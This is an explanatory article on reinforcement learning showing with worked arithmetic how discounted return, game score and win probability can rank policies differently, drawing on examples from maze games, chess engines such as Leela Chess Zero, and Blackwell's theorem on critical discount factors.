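# Discounted reward, score and winning in reinforcement learning: when maximising one does not deliver the others

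## Reward, return, score and winning: the basic quantities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each decision the program receives a number, the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that its later decisions earn more reward. Researchers have long tested these methods on games, partly because games are easy to repeat and their results are easy to record. Three common measures of how well a program plays are the discounted reward it collects, the points it scores and the share of games it wins. These sometimes rise and fall together, and people often talk as if they always did, but simple arithmetic shows that the best possible way of playing by one measure can be a poor one by another.

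### A maze, a guard and some coins

In a small computer game, the player starts at one end of a maze and wins by reaching an exit at the other end. A guard roams the corridors, and the game ends in a loss if the guard catches the player. Coins lie in the side passages, and the screen shows a running total of points for the coins picked up.

The *agent* is the program that controls the player. Everything else, including the guard, belongs to the *environment*. Time is divided into *steps*, and the agent makes one decision at each step. The *state* is the whole situation at a given step, including where the player and the guard are and which coins remain. An *action* is what the agent does next, which here is a move up, down, left or right. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The rule may specify one action or assign probabilities to several. An *episode* is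 one complete game, from the starting position to a *terminal state*, after which nothing more happens. These terms are standard across the field, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length survey, defines them in much the same way.

The reward is the number that the learning algorithm receives at each step, and whoever sets up the training chooses it. In the maze, that person could use the points for each coin as the reward. They could instead give 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else, which is a *terminal reward*, one that arrives only when the game ends. They could also alter the game's points, as engineers have done with Atari games by limiting every reward to the range −1 to 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) criticised this practice for changing the objective.

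### Adding the rewards up

The *total return* of an episode is the plain sum of its rewards. If the game ends at step T,

total return = r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The *discounted return* shrinks each reward according to how long it takes to arrive:

discounted return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^T·r_T

Here γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 the two sums are the same. A common default is 0.99, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) uses as its starting point. Discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that might never end and favours reaching a goal sooner. Most games end, but practitioners usually keep a discount anyway because neural networks train more stably with one.

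Murphy interprets discounting as assuming that the game has a probability of 1 − γ of stopping after every step. With γ = 0.99, the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, so it lasts 100 steps on average. In general the average length is 1/(1−γ). This number is the *effective horizon*, roughly the span over which rewards still count appreciably. It is also the sum of the discount weights, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ).

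The effective horizon is 100 steps for γ = 0.99, about 333 for γ = 0.997 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. A reward's weight falls gradually with its distance in time, to about 37% at one horizon and about 5% at three.

Small changes in γ near 1 therefore change the horizon substantially. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives the example of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, which correspond to horizons of about 33, 50 and 100 steps. For this reason, the paper uses the horizon rather than γ to predict how much training passes before an agent switches from one policy to another.

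A step can also cover different amounts of time. In Atari experiments, each action usually repeats for four frames of the game (Castro, 2025, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*). A horizon of 100 steps is then 400 frames, or less than seven seconds of play at sixty frames a second.

The *value function* is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from a given state onward. The discounted return from one step equals the reward at that step plus γ times the discounted return from the next step. After each move, the algorithm can therefore add the reward it has just received to γ times its estimate for the new state, and shift its estimate for the previous state a little towards this sum, called the *learning target*.

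The meaning of a value depends on γ. Suppose the maze agent receives a terminal reward of 1 for a win. With γ = 1, an accurate value is the probability of winning from that state. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.37 could mean either a 37% chance of winning immediately or a certain win 100 steps later.

### Three quantities and who fixes them

Write π for a policy and E for the average over all the chance events in the game and in the policy's own choices. The three quantities are then:

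| Quantity | Formula | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Win probability | P(win), when the agent follows π | The rules of the game |
| Expected score | E[points at the end of the game] | The game's designer |
| Expected discounted return | E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^T·r_T] | The engineer, who chooses both the rewards and γ |

The win probability is defined only for a stated opponent or setting, since a faster guard would lower it for every policy. Researchers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from the *win rate*, the share of games won in a sample. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, to measure the accuracy of this estimate. With n independent games, the win rate lies within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the true probability, with a confidence of at least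 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is about 14 percentage points for 100 games and about 4 points for 1,000.

A different person, with different aims, sets the score. Castro notes that professional designers made the Atari games for people to enjoy, not for research. The designer of the maze might well put the most valuable coins in the passages where the guard is most dangerous, because temptation makes for a better game. The designer would then be using points to draw the player away from the exit.

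The discounted return depends on the engineer's choice of reward and of discount factor γ, and the choice of γ is easy to overlook. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that γ should ideally come from the task, because it is part of what the agent maximises, but observes that in practice it has become another setting to tune.

There is one case in which the discounted return comes close to the win probability. With a terminal reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, every term in the sum vanishes except the last. Write 1(win) for a quantity that equals 1 if the agent wins and 0 if it does not. The total return is then just 1(win), and its average is exactly the win probability. The discounted return is γ^T·1(win), and its average, as Adalat and colleagues show, is

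E[γ^T·1(win)]

The two differ only by the factor γ^T. When every game has the same fixed length, this factor is the same for all policies and cannot change their ranking. But when a game ends as soon as somebody wins, T depends on how the agent plays, so the ranking can change a great deal.

### One game, three best policies

Suppose the maze agent can choose among three policies. Policy A waits in doorways until the guard has passed. Policy B runs straight for the exit. Policy C collects coins in the side passages before heading for the exit. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that all games under the same policy last equally long, whether won or lost.

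| Policy | Length of game | Win probability | Expected score | Expected discounted return (1 for a win, γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cautious) | 300 steps | 0.90 | 100 | 0.044 |
| B (fast) | 50 steps | 0.60 | 80 | 0.363 |
| C (collecting) | 600 steps | 0.30 | 200 | 0.0007 |

The expected discounted return in the last column is the probability of winning multiplied by the discount weight at the step when the win arrives. Under A, a win arrives at step 300, where the weight is 0.99^300, or about 0.049. A wins nine games in ten, so its return is 0.9 × 0.049 = 0.044. Under B, the weight at step 50 is 0.605, so the return is 0.6 × 0.605 = 0.363. Under C, the weight at step 600 is 0.0024, so the return is 0.3 × 0.0024, which is less than 0.001.

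A is the best policy for winning, C for score and B for discounted reward. B's discounted reward, in the last column, is more than eight times A's. An algorithm that maximised discounted reward perfectly would therefore choose B and lose four games in ten, even though A loses only one in ten. The gap in discounted reward is so large because, in the power-cable picture, A's careful route is rewarded only if the power stays on for 300 steps, which happens about one time in twenty when the risk of losing power is 1% per step.

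With γ = 0.99, using the points as the reward does not work either for an engineer who cares about score. If the points come in at a steady rate throughout the game, the discounted sums are about 32 for A, 63 for B and 33 for C. B again comes first despite having the lowest score of the three, because it collects its 80 points within the first 50 steps. C collects 200 points, but most of them arrive after the discount weights have become very small.

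Both problems come from the length of the horizon. At γ = 0.999, A ranks above B under the terminal reward, by 0.67 to 0.57, and C ranks first under the points reward, with about 150 against 86 for A and 78 for B. The engineer still has to choose between a reward that favours A and one that favours C, and adjusting γ cannot settle that choice.

These numbers are invented, and a real maze would offer many policies between the three. The measures conflict when a policy must give up some speed, safety or points to gain another. A quick, safe route that passed all the coins would be best on every measure, and the distinction would then have no practical effect.

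### What the agent trains on and what researchers report

The *training objective* is the quantity a learning algorithm maximises, and the *evaluation measure* is the quantity researchers use to judge the finished agent. In work on games, the two often differ. Castro points out that most agents train on discounted reward, while papers on Atari report the average undiscounted sum of rewards per episode. Two older papers, *Reward Tweaking* (2020) and *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020), describe the same difference as normal practice.

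An undiscounted measure is worth reporting because the best policy depends on γ. Two agents with different discount factors have different objectives, and neither objective is a fair test of the other agent. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with small forks in a path. At one fork, the left branch is best when γ is below 0.5 and the right branch when it is above. A choice between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 one step later has the same threshold, since 2γ exceeds 1 only when γ exceeds 0.5. At another fork, the left branch is best for very small and very large γ, and the right branch for values in between.

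Scoring every agent by its undiscounted total reward makes the scores comparable. But a disappointing score could then mean either that the agent learned badly or that it learned a different objective well. Castro thinks this mismatch between training and evaluation may even be useful as a kind of test, but proposes that papers state the discount factor used for each and evaluate all the agents they compare with the same one. For Atari, the evaluation discount factor would normally be 1.

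Return and score do not always differ. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ = 1. In this training, the model often receives a single reward at the end, such as a mark for a correct answer. Without discounting, the return equals that reward however long the answer is.

An "episode" can mean a whole game or a single life. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and some software libraries end the training episode whenever the player loses one. According to Castro, CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 do this by default, while Dopamine and Gymnasium do not. If the episode ends when a life is lost, the return for earlier moves excludes points scored in later lives, although the on-screen score still includes them.

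Pong has a winner, the first side to reach 21 points, but many Atari games, including Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, have a score and no winning state. Clearing one screen brings on another, and play continues until the lives run out or the experiment reaches its step limit. The win probability is undefined for these games unless someone adds an external criterion, such as a target score. Researchers usually compare the agent with a person instead and report a "human-normalised" score. Castro notes that this person is the games tester whom the developers of DQN, an influential Atari-playing agent, employed for their 2015 paper.

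## Discounting a win: quick wins, slow wins and delayed defeats

In the maze, policy A wins 90% of its games and policy B wins 60%, but B had the higher expected discounted return with a terminal reward of 1 for a win and a discount factor of 0.99. The reward recorded wins and losses correctly, so discounting alone caused the wrong ranking. A terminal reward is the simplest setting for studying this effect because no intermediate rewards, such as coins or points, contribute to the return.

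### How much winning a discount can cost

The objective for this reward, as in the previous section, is E[γ^T·1(win)], where T is the step at which the game ends. Lost games contribute nothing to it, so it splits into two factors:

E[γ^T·1(win)] = P(win) × E[γ^T, in games the agent wins]

The objective is the probability of winning multiplied by the average discount weight at the moment of victory. A policy can raise it by winning more often or by winning sooner, and a learning algorithm that maximises it will give up some of one for more of the other when that raises the product. The timing of defeats does not matter here, because a loss at step 5 and a loss at step 5,000 both return 0.

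Adalat and colleagues prove that the trade disappears when every game lasts exactly H steps, because the same weight, γ^H, then applies to every policy. One of their test games always lasts 20 rounds. It is a version of the Stag Hunt, in which two players choose between hunting a stag together and hunting a hare alone. They trained agents on it with γ = 0.99, but by their theorem this discount could not change which policies were best.

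Most games can end early, on a win or on an irreversible failure. Suppose that H is now only the maximum length. Whenever the agent wins, T is at most H, so the weight γ^T lies between γ^H and 1. Averaging over all games gives

γ^H·P(win) ≤ E[γ^T·1(win)] ≤ P(win)

The discounted value never overstates the win probability, and it understates it by at most 1 − γ^H. Adalat and colleagues call the shortfall the discount bias. To keep it to ξ or less for every policy, it is enough that γ^H is at least 1 − ξ, or

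γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

No smaller γ would be enough in general, because a policy that always wins on the last permitted step has a bias of exactly 1 − γ^H.

This is a statement about values, and an engineer will care more about games lost. How much win probability can an agent give up by maximising discounted return? The same ξ is a limit on that too. Let D be the policy with the highest discounted return and W the policy with the highest win probability. Then

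P(win) under D ≥ discounted return of D (the discounted value never overstates)

discounted return of D ≥ discounted return of W (D has the highest)

discounted return of W ≥ P(win) under W − ξ (the bias is at most ξ)

So D wins at most ξ less often than W.

This requires a very high γ. For games of up to 1,000 steps and a permitted loss of one percentage point, γ must be at least 0.99^(1/1000), or about 0.99999. Its effective horizon is about 100,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the longest game. For small ξ, the required horizon is roughly H/ξ. Matching the horizon to the length of the game gives only a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.999 and H = 1,000, γ^H is 0.37, so the bound permits a loss of 63 percentage points.

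Adalat and colleagues trained with about that ratio in their pursuit games, where guards chase intruders around a grid for up to 100 steps and γ was 0.99. In one version, two intruders each had to reach a goal without any collision, and the selected agents still managed this in 97.5% of fresh test games. The bound describes the worst case, and a discount does little harm in a game where the quickest route is also a safe one. Adalat and colleagues set γ to 1 for three other groups of games, which had limits of 256 or 1,000 steps.

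If a game has no maximum length, the bound guarantees nothing, because γ^H falls towards zero as H grows. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proves a weaker result that still applies: as γ approaches 1, the best achievable discounted value of reaching a target state approaches the best achievable probability of ever reaching it. Because this result only describes the limit, it does not supply a safe γ for a particular game.

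### The price of a hundred steps

The size of the trade is easy to work out for a pair of options. One option wins with probability p1 at step t, and the other wins with probability p2 a further 100 steps later. The agent prefers the quick one when

p1·γ^t > p2·γ^(t+100), that is, when p1/p2 > γ^100

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 0.37, so an agent would choose a 40% chance of winning now over a certain win in 100 steps. The threshold rises to 0.74 at γ = 0.997 and 0.90 at γ = 0.999, where the agent would still accept a nearly 10% chance of not winning to save 100 steps.

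The threshold depends only on the gap between the two wins, not on the step t, so the agent makes the same trade at the start of a game as near the end. The table gives the threshold for other gaps.

| γ | Win 10 steps sooner | Win 100 steps sooner | Win 1,000 steps sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.997 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.99999 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

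In the maze, B's chance of winning is two-thirds of A's, but its win comes 250 steps sooner. The two policies tie when γ^250 = 2/3, at a γ of about 0.9984. Below that value the best policy is B, which runs for the exit, and above it the best is A, which waits for the guard to pass. An engineer who moved γ from 0.997 to 0.999 for training stability would change the best policy from B to A without changing the reward or the rules.

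### When losing costs a point

Many engineers also give a reward of −1 for a loss. Without a discount this is harmless. If there are no draws, the expected reward becomes P(win) − P(loss), which equals 2·P(win) − 1 and puts policies in the same order as the win probability. With a discount, the objective is

E[γ^T·1(win)] − E[γ^T·1(loss)]

and the timing of defeats now matters, because a later loss subtracts less.

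Suppose an agent has fallen far behind. It can defend passively and lose for certain at step 500, or launch a counterattack at step 10 that wins one time in five and otherwise loses immediately. With γ = 0.99, the passive defence is worth −0.99^500, or about −0.007. The counterattack is worth (0.2 − 0.8) × 0.99^10, or about −0.54, so the agent chooses the passive defence even though it is certain to lose.

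| γ | Certain defeat at step 500 | 20% chance of winning at step 10 | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.007 | −0.54 | Defeat |
| 0.997 | −0.22 | −0.58 | Defeat |
| 0.999 | −0.61 | −0.59 | Counterattack, narrowly |
| 1 | −1 | −0.60 | Counterattack |

At γ = 0.99, the agent would not try the counterattack unless it had almost a 50% chance of success. More generally, suppose an agent can delay the result by d steps without changing its win probability p. The delay multiplies its expected return, 2p − 1, by γ^d. This raises the return when p is below one half and lowers it when p is above one half, so the agent stalls when it is behind and hurries when it is ahead.

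Stalling can improve an agent's chance of winning, since a long game gives the opponent more chances to blunder. An undiscounted agent already has this reason to stall. Discounting adds another, which applies even when stalling does not make a win more likely.

Setting the reward for a loss back to 0 removes this incentive. The passive defence is then worth 0 and the counterattack 0.18, even at γ = 0.99. In games between two learning agents, this change also gives the opponents a small common interest in finishing quickly, because their discounted returns add up to γ^T, which is larger in shorter games. With rewards of 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, the returns always cancel, so the agents' interests are exactly opposed.

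### When a discount fits the task

Speed sometimes has real value, which the examples so far have ignored. A person may want an answer today or be paying for every minute of computing time, and a discount then represents the value of finishing sooner. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) counts this as one of the cases in which γ is part of the problem itself, and notes that (1 − γ)/γ acts as an interest rate.

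Discounting can favour speed more strongly than most people would want. At γ = 0.99, each step of delay reduces the value of a win by 1%. For an Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second, the value halves in 69 steps, or under five seconds. Few people would give up half their chance of winning to finish five seconds sooner. Someone who does value speed can calculate γ from a trade they would accept. If they would accept at most a fall in win probability from 90% to 89% to finish 100 steps sooner, then γ should be (0.89/0.90)^(1/100), or about 0.9999. Even this assumes that every extra step reduces the value by the same proportion, which poorly describes the preferences of someone with a fixed deadline.

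A different defence uses Murphy's reading of γ as the chance that play continues. If a power cut has a 1% chance of stopping the maze game at every step, the chance of still playing at step T is 0.99^T. The objective E[γ^T·1(win)] is then exactly the probability of winning before the power fails, and B is the best policy. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) derives the general result that maximising a discounted reward for reaching a target means maximising the probability of reaching it before failure and within a random time limit.

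This makes the discounted return a true win probability, but for a game that a power cut can end at any step. It justifies the discount only where such interruptions happen at about that rate. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* points out that a constant γ also assumes the risk of stopping is the same whatever the agent does, and may be inaccurate where the ending depends on states or actions. In most games the ending depends on both, as when the guard catches the player because of where the player went.

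Time limits are a better reason to hurry. Suppose the maze game stops at step 250 and an unfinished game counts as a loss. Policy A, which takes 300 steps, now never wins, and B is the best policy even at γ = 1. The agent hurries only as much as the rules require. It needs to know how much time has passed, because a detour that is worthwhile with 200 steps left may lose the game with 20 left. Adalat and colleagues therefore include the elapsed time in the state.

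The way a game is scored when it reaches the limit also matters. If an unfinished game counts as a draw, worth 0 when a loss is worth −1, a losing agent has good reason to stall even without a discount. Some StarCraft agents avoided defeat by lifting their buildings into the air. Whether stalling is a fault depends on whether the training's designer meant a draw to be worth so much more than a loss.

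### Won games left unfinished

Setting γ to 1 removes the incentive to rush, but the agent may then never finish. An undiscounted agent with a terminal reward values each state at its probability of winning, so a move that wins immediately has the same value as one that leads to a certain win fifty moves later. The agent can choose the slower move, reach another winning position and delay again. If it keeps delaying, it never wins, even though it could win from every position it reaches.

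Programs modelled on AlphaZero show this tendency clearly. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates a position's expected result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the program uses these estimates to search possible continuations and choose a move. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a study of alternative chess rules, includes a game in which White is clearly winning and has a tempting check available. According to the commentary, AlphaZero "is only optimised for achieving an end result".

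*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) measured delays in winning at Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of pieces. The agents received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and nothing in their training favoured a faster win. In one position, the agent could complete its chain in a single move. The researchers ran its search 100 times, and most runs gave a higher probability to a different move, which won one turn later. In another position, the agent could not lose if it played correctly, and it rated nearly every move as almost certain to win. In 49 of 100 continuations from there, it took more moves than it needed.

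The paper suggests the same explanation for a late move that commentators called "slack" in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, but indifference to the winning margin could explain the move equally well.

Delay is fairly safe in Hex, because each move fills a cell and the board eventually fills up. It is riskier in chess, where pieces can move back and forth and a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (Brausch, 2020), a May 2020 post by Oliver Brausch, the developer of the chess engine OliThink, describes a game that came within a move of that limit. According to the post, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method, had been winning against the engine Stockfish since move 40. It promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen at move 135, let Stockfish's king take its last knight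 at move 143, and gave checkmate at move 192, 49 moves after that capture. Brausch's impression was that Leela gave away pieces for nothing in won endgames and played properly only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply.

The evaluations recorded with the game fit that impression. Leela's estimate of its own advantage fell from 92 pawns at move 135 to 7 at move 183, then jumped to 128 three moves later, shortly before the mate. Almost any move kept the win while the draw was far off, but as the draw came closer, aimless moves began to put the win at risk, and the search could then distinguish them from better moves by their value.

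One game is not enough to isolate the cause, and there were other possible causes. A reply in the forum thread *Leela endgame training?* attributed similar shuffling to rescoring training games with endgame tablebases, which list the correct result of positions with few pieces. Rescoring could itself encourage delay, because a training game that drifted to a draw from a won position would still teach the network that the position was a win.

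Some chess players see no problem with slow wins, and they would be right if the engine never made mistakes. A contributor to *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match cleanly* pointed out that a win is worth one point however long it takes. If the rules awarded 1.1 points for winning in 90 moves and 1.2 for winning in 80, Leela would learn to mate sooner. But a real engine has some small chance of going wrong on every move, so a longer game gives it more chances to throw away the win.

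*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes an agent that lost points in this way. The network was trained by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after each move. The researchers labelled every forced checkmate as 100%, whether it took three moves or thirty, so in strong positions several moves shared the top value. The agent had no memory of its earlier moves and could switch between plans without completing any. In one game it passed over a mate in three for a mate in five. Sometimes it drew games that it had all but won, and the researchers warn that it could also lose them. To prevent this, when the agent rated all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish agreed, they had it play the one that Stockfish ranked highest.

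The researchers also suspect that this weakness helps to explain a gap in the agent's results. Its rating in fast online games was 2895 against people but 2299 against other programs. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, so the agent has to complete the win. Another possible explanation is that ratings from the two groups of players are hard to compare.

In principle, any γ below 1 would break the ties by making a sooner win worth more, but the discount has to be slight enough not to lose games and strong enough for the network to detect. At γ = 0.99999, the γ that Adalat and colleagues' bound requires for a 1,000-step game, winning two steps sooner raises the value of the win by about 0.00002. A network whose estimates are off by even a tenth of a percentage point could not reliably distinguish the sooner win from the later one.

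Leela's developers instead separated speed from winning. Leela Chess Zero's *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (2020) announced a "moves left head", an extra output of the neural network that predicts how long the game will last. The developers hoped the search would use it to choose shorter routes to a win and reduce the "shuffling". They also planned to use it when generating training games, so that later networks would learn from games with less shuffling. *Road to Perfection* (Haque and colleagues, 2021) lists the moves left head among Leela's additions to the original AlphaZero.

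According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the search multiplies the predicted difference in game length by an adjustable slope and adds the result to a move's value as a bonus. By default, the bonus is at most 0.03 and applies only when the game is nearly decided, with a value above 0.80 or below −0.80. Values run from −1 to 1, so if draws are ignored, 0.80 means a 90% chance of winning and a bonus of 0.03 is equivalent to one and a half percentage points. The bonus can therefore make up for only a small loss of winning chances, however much time a move saves. A discount of 0.99 has no such cap or threshold. For a championship final against Stockfish, Leela's team raised the maximum bonus to 0.1, or five percentage points.

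The bonus favours shorter wins when Leela is ahead and longer losses when it is behind, as a discount does with rewards of 1 and −1, but the cap keeps the bonus small. In the counterattack example, the passive defence has a value of −1 and the attack −0.6, so a bonus of 0.03 for losing slowly would be far too small to change the choice. A month after the release, a forum user wrote that the new output helped a great deal, though Leela still did not always finish promptly.

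## Rewards along the way: how a discounted agent can circle and never finish

When the only reward is for winning at the end, discounting makes an agent hurry. Many tasks also penalise every step or give small rewards along the way, and discounting can then have the opposite effect. A penalty of 1 per step adds up without limit if the agent never finishes, but its discounted sum is only 100 at γ = 0.99. If finishing means taking a penalty larger than that soon, the best discounted policy may be never to finish.

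### A walk of five steps

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, give a very small example. A robot stands on a line of positions numbered 0 to 5, and its goal is position 5. At each step it moves one place left or right, except that a move left from position 0 leaves it where it is. A step from position x costs x + 1, so the steps get dearer towards the goal, and the costs stop once the robot arrives. (A cost is just a negative reward.)

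Walking straight from 0 to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing left against the end of the line costs 1 per step for as long as the robot keeps doing it. The discounted costs are

walk: 1 + 2γ + 3γ² + 4γ³ + 5γ⁴

stay: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ)

| γ | Walk to the goal | Stay at 0 forever | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.4 | 10 | Stay |
| 0.95 | 13.1 | 20 | Walk |
| 0.99 | 14.6 | 100 | Walk |
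| 1 | 15 | infinite | Walk |

Multiplying both sums by 1 − γ and simplifying shows that staying has the smaller discounted penalty when 5γ⁴ < 1 + γ + γ² + γ³, which holds for γ below about 0.916. At γ = 0.9, after 15 steps the robot has already accumulated as much undiscounted penalty as it would have on the whole walk. It still does not set off, because its state has not changed and so the comparison has the same result.

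An effective horizon longer than the task doesn't guarantee that the robot finishes. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps, twice the length of the walk, but a robot that starts at position 1 turns back and stays at 0. One that starts at position 2 walks to the goal, because the γ needed to finish depends on the starting position. This threshold is about 0.907 from position 1, 0.863 from position 2 and 0.586 from position 3. From position 4 the robot finishes at any γ.

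Proposition 3 of the paper generalises the example. Suppose that from the starting state one policy reaches the goal at a finite total cost, and another enters a cycle. Then for some positive step costs and some discount factor, the best discounted policy never reaches the goal, so its total cost is infinite. The proof compares the two policies as above. If one lap of an N-step cycle has a discounted cost of c, circling forever has a discounted cost of c/(1−γ^N), and suitable step costs and γ make this less than the discounted cost of the best route to the goal.

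Because the proposition lets the costs vary as well as γ, it does not show that every task with a cycle in it has this problem at every γ. For fixed costs and predictable moves, a high enough γ always gets the robot to the goal. If every step costs at least c and the cheapest route costs C in total, then never finishing has a discounted cost of at least c/(1−γ), while the route's is at most C. The agent is therefore sure to finish when

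1/(1−γ) > C/c

In the line world this requires a horizon of more than 15 steps, or γ above 0.933, which is slightly more than the robot needs. The horizon has to match the total penalty along the route divided by the smallest penalty for a single step, which can be far more than the number of steps in the route.

In the two-dimensional version in *Reward Tweaking*, an agent crosses a grid to reach the right-hand wall and receives −1 per step, but only −0.5 per step in a puddle in the middle. The best possible total is −6.5. For γ below about 0.7, the best discounted policy is to settle in the puddle, which gives a total of −11. In general, staying forever where each step gives −0.5 has a higher discounted return than walking k steps to the exit at −1 each when γ^k is less than one half. At γ = 0.99, that happens when the exit is at least 69 steps away.

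Georgiev and colleagues concede that a careful choice of γ could avoid the trap, but they regard discounting as a heuristic and prefer to minimise the actual cost in time, energy or money, with costs ending at the goal. They also examine a common alternative, minimising the average cost per step while the robot returns to the start after each arrival, and find that the robot can still circle. In the line world, staying at 0 costs an average of 1 per step. Five moves and a reset cost 15 over six steps, or 2.5 on average. The robot would need a bonus of more than 9 for each arrival to make the walk the better choice.

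### A game that changes with the discount

Raising γ solves the problem in the line world, but it appears not to in an example from *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024). The game has two ordinary states and an exit. In state 1, the agent can stay or move to state 2, and either choice gives a reward of −1. In state 2, it can leave through the exit for a reward of −1 or return to state 1 for a reward of γ.

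| Policy | Discounted return from state 1 | Discounted return from state 2 | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move to state 2, then leave | −1 − γ | −1 | −2 from state 1, −1 from state 2 |
| Circle between the two states | −1 | 0 | −∞ |

Staying in state 1 forever has a discounted return of −1/(1−γ), which is worse than circling, so circling is the best discounted policy for every γ between 0 and 1. But each lap earns −1 and then γ, a net loss of 1 − γ, so the undiscounted total falls without limit and no policy has a worse one. In one sentence of their introduction, Yin and colleagues attribute this failure to the policy that leaves, but their table of returns shows that the circling policy is the one that fails. They conclude that bringing γ closer to 1 can fail to help in environments with cycles.

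But one of the rewards in this game is equal to γ. If an engineer raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99, the reward for going back rises by the same amount, and the loss per lap falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The agent becomes more patient, but the game also changes so that circling loses less reward.

Now fix that reward at 0.9. An agent in state 2 can leave at once for −1, or make one more lap and then leave, which is worth 0.9 − γ − γ². The extra lap is better when

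γ² + γ − 1 < 0.9

which means γ below about 0.966. If one more lap is worthwhile, so is the next, and the agent never leaves. Above 0.966 it leaves at the first opportunity, so an ordinary γ of 0.99 is enough.

For any other fixed reward c, the agent circles while γ² + γ − 1 < c. The threshold for γ is 0.9967 when c = 0.99 and 0.9997 when c = 0.999. For c between 0 and 1, the threshold is higher than c, so an agent with γ = c always circles. At c = 1, the rewards in a lap sum to zero. If the agent starts in state 1 and circles, its running total never drops below −1, whereas leaving lowers the total by 2, so circling really is the better policy.

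### Blackwell's theorem and the critical discount

The repaired game's behaviour is an instance of a general theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. His *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) studied problems with finitely many states and actions, and treated the undiscounted case as the limit of discounted ones. According to the lecture notes *Blackwell Optimality*, if there are finitely many states and each offers finitely many actions, there is a number below 1 and a single stationary policy (one that chooses its action from the current state alone) that is optimal for every discount factor between that number and 1. The rewards and transition probabilities must also stay the same as γ varies, a condition that Yin and colleagues' example breaks.

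Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023). For a fixed policy, the discounted return from any state is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' returns is also such a ratio, so it is either zero everywhere or crosses zero at only finitely many values of γ. With finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many policies to compare, because it is enough to consider stationary policies that pick one definite action in each state. The order of the policies therefore stops changing once γ passes some value below 1.

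*Reward Tweaking* gives perhaps the simplest example. Going left earns 0.5 now and 0.5 a step later, while going right earns nothing now and 2 a step later. The discounted returns are 0.5 + 0.5γ and 2γ, which are equal at γ = 1/3. Above that value, the agent goes right and collects the larger total.

A policy that is optimal for all γ close to 1 also has the highest average reward per step in the long run. This rules out the circling above, because a circling agent loses a fixed amount per lap forever, while an agent that has left loses nothing more. For games of limited length, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that such a policy also has the highest total return. As γ approaches 1, every policy's discounted return approaches its total return, so a policy whose discounted return is at least as high as any other's for all γ close to 1 must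 also have at least as high a total return. The same paper notes that a finite collection of problems has a common critical discount, the largest of the individual ones. Yin and colleagues' example is an infinite collection, with a different game for each γ, and its critical discounts approach 1 with no largest value.

Below the critical value, raising γ can make matters worse. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent chooses once among three options:

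| Option | Rewards | Discounted return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 now | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 now, then 6, then −8 | 6γ − 8γ² | −2 |
| 3 | 0 now, then 8/3, then −16/9 | (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ² | 8/9 |

Option 1 has the highest total and is the best discounted choice for γ up to 1/4. Option 2, which has the lowest total, is best between 1/4 and 1/2, and option 1 is best again above 1/2. Raising γ from 0.2 to 0.3 would therefore lower the total from 1 to −2. The paper also proves that the best policy can switch back and forth between two alternatives any number of times, at any chosen values of γ.

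At γ = 3/4 exactly, option 3 ties with option 1, so an algorithm could return either. Option 1 is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, but 3/4 is the value above which every optimal policy is the right one. Grand-Clément and Petrik call this higher value the Blackwell discount factor, and complain that earlier papers often confused it with the lower one.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

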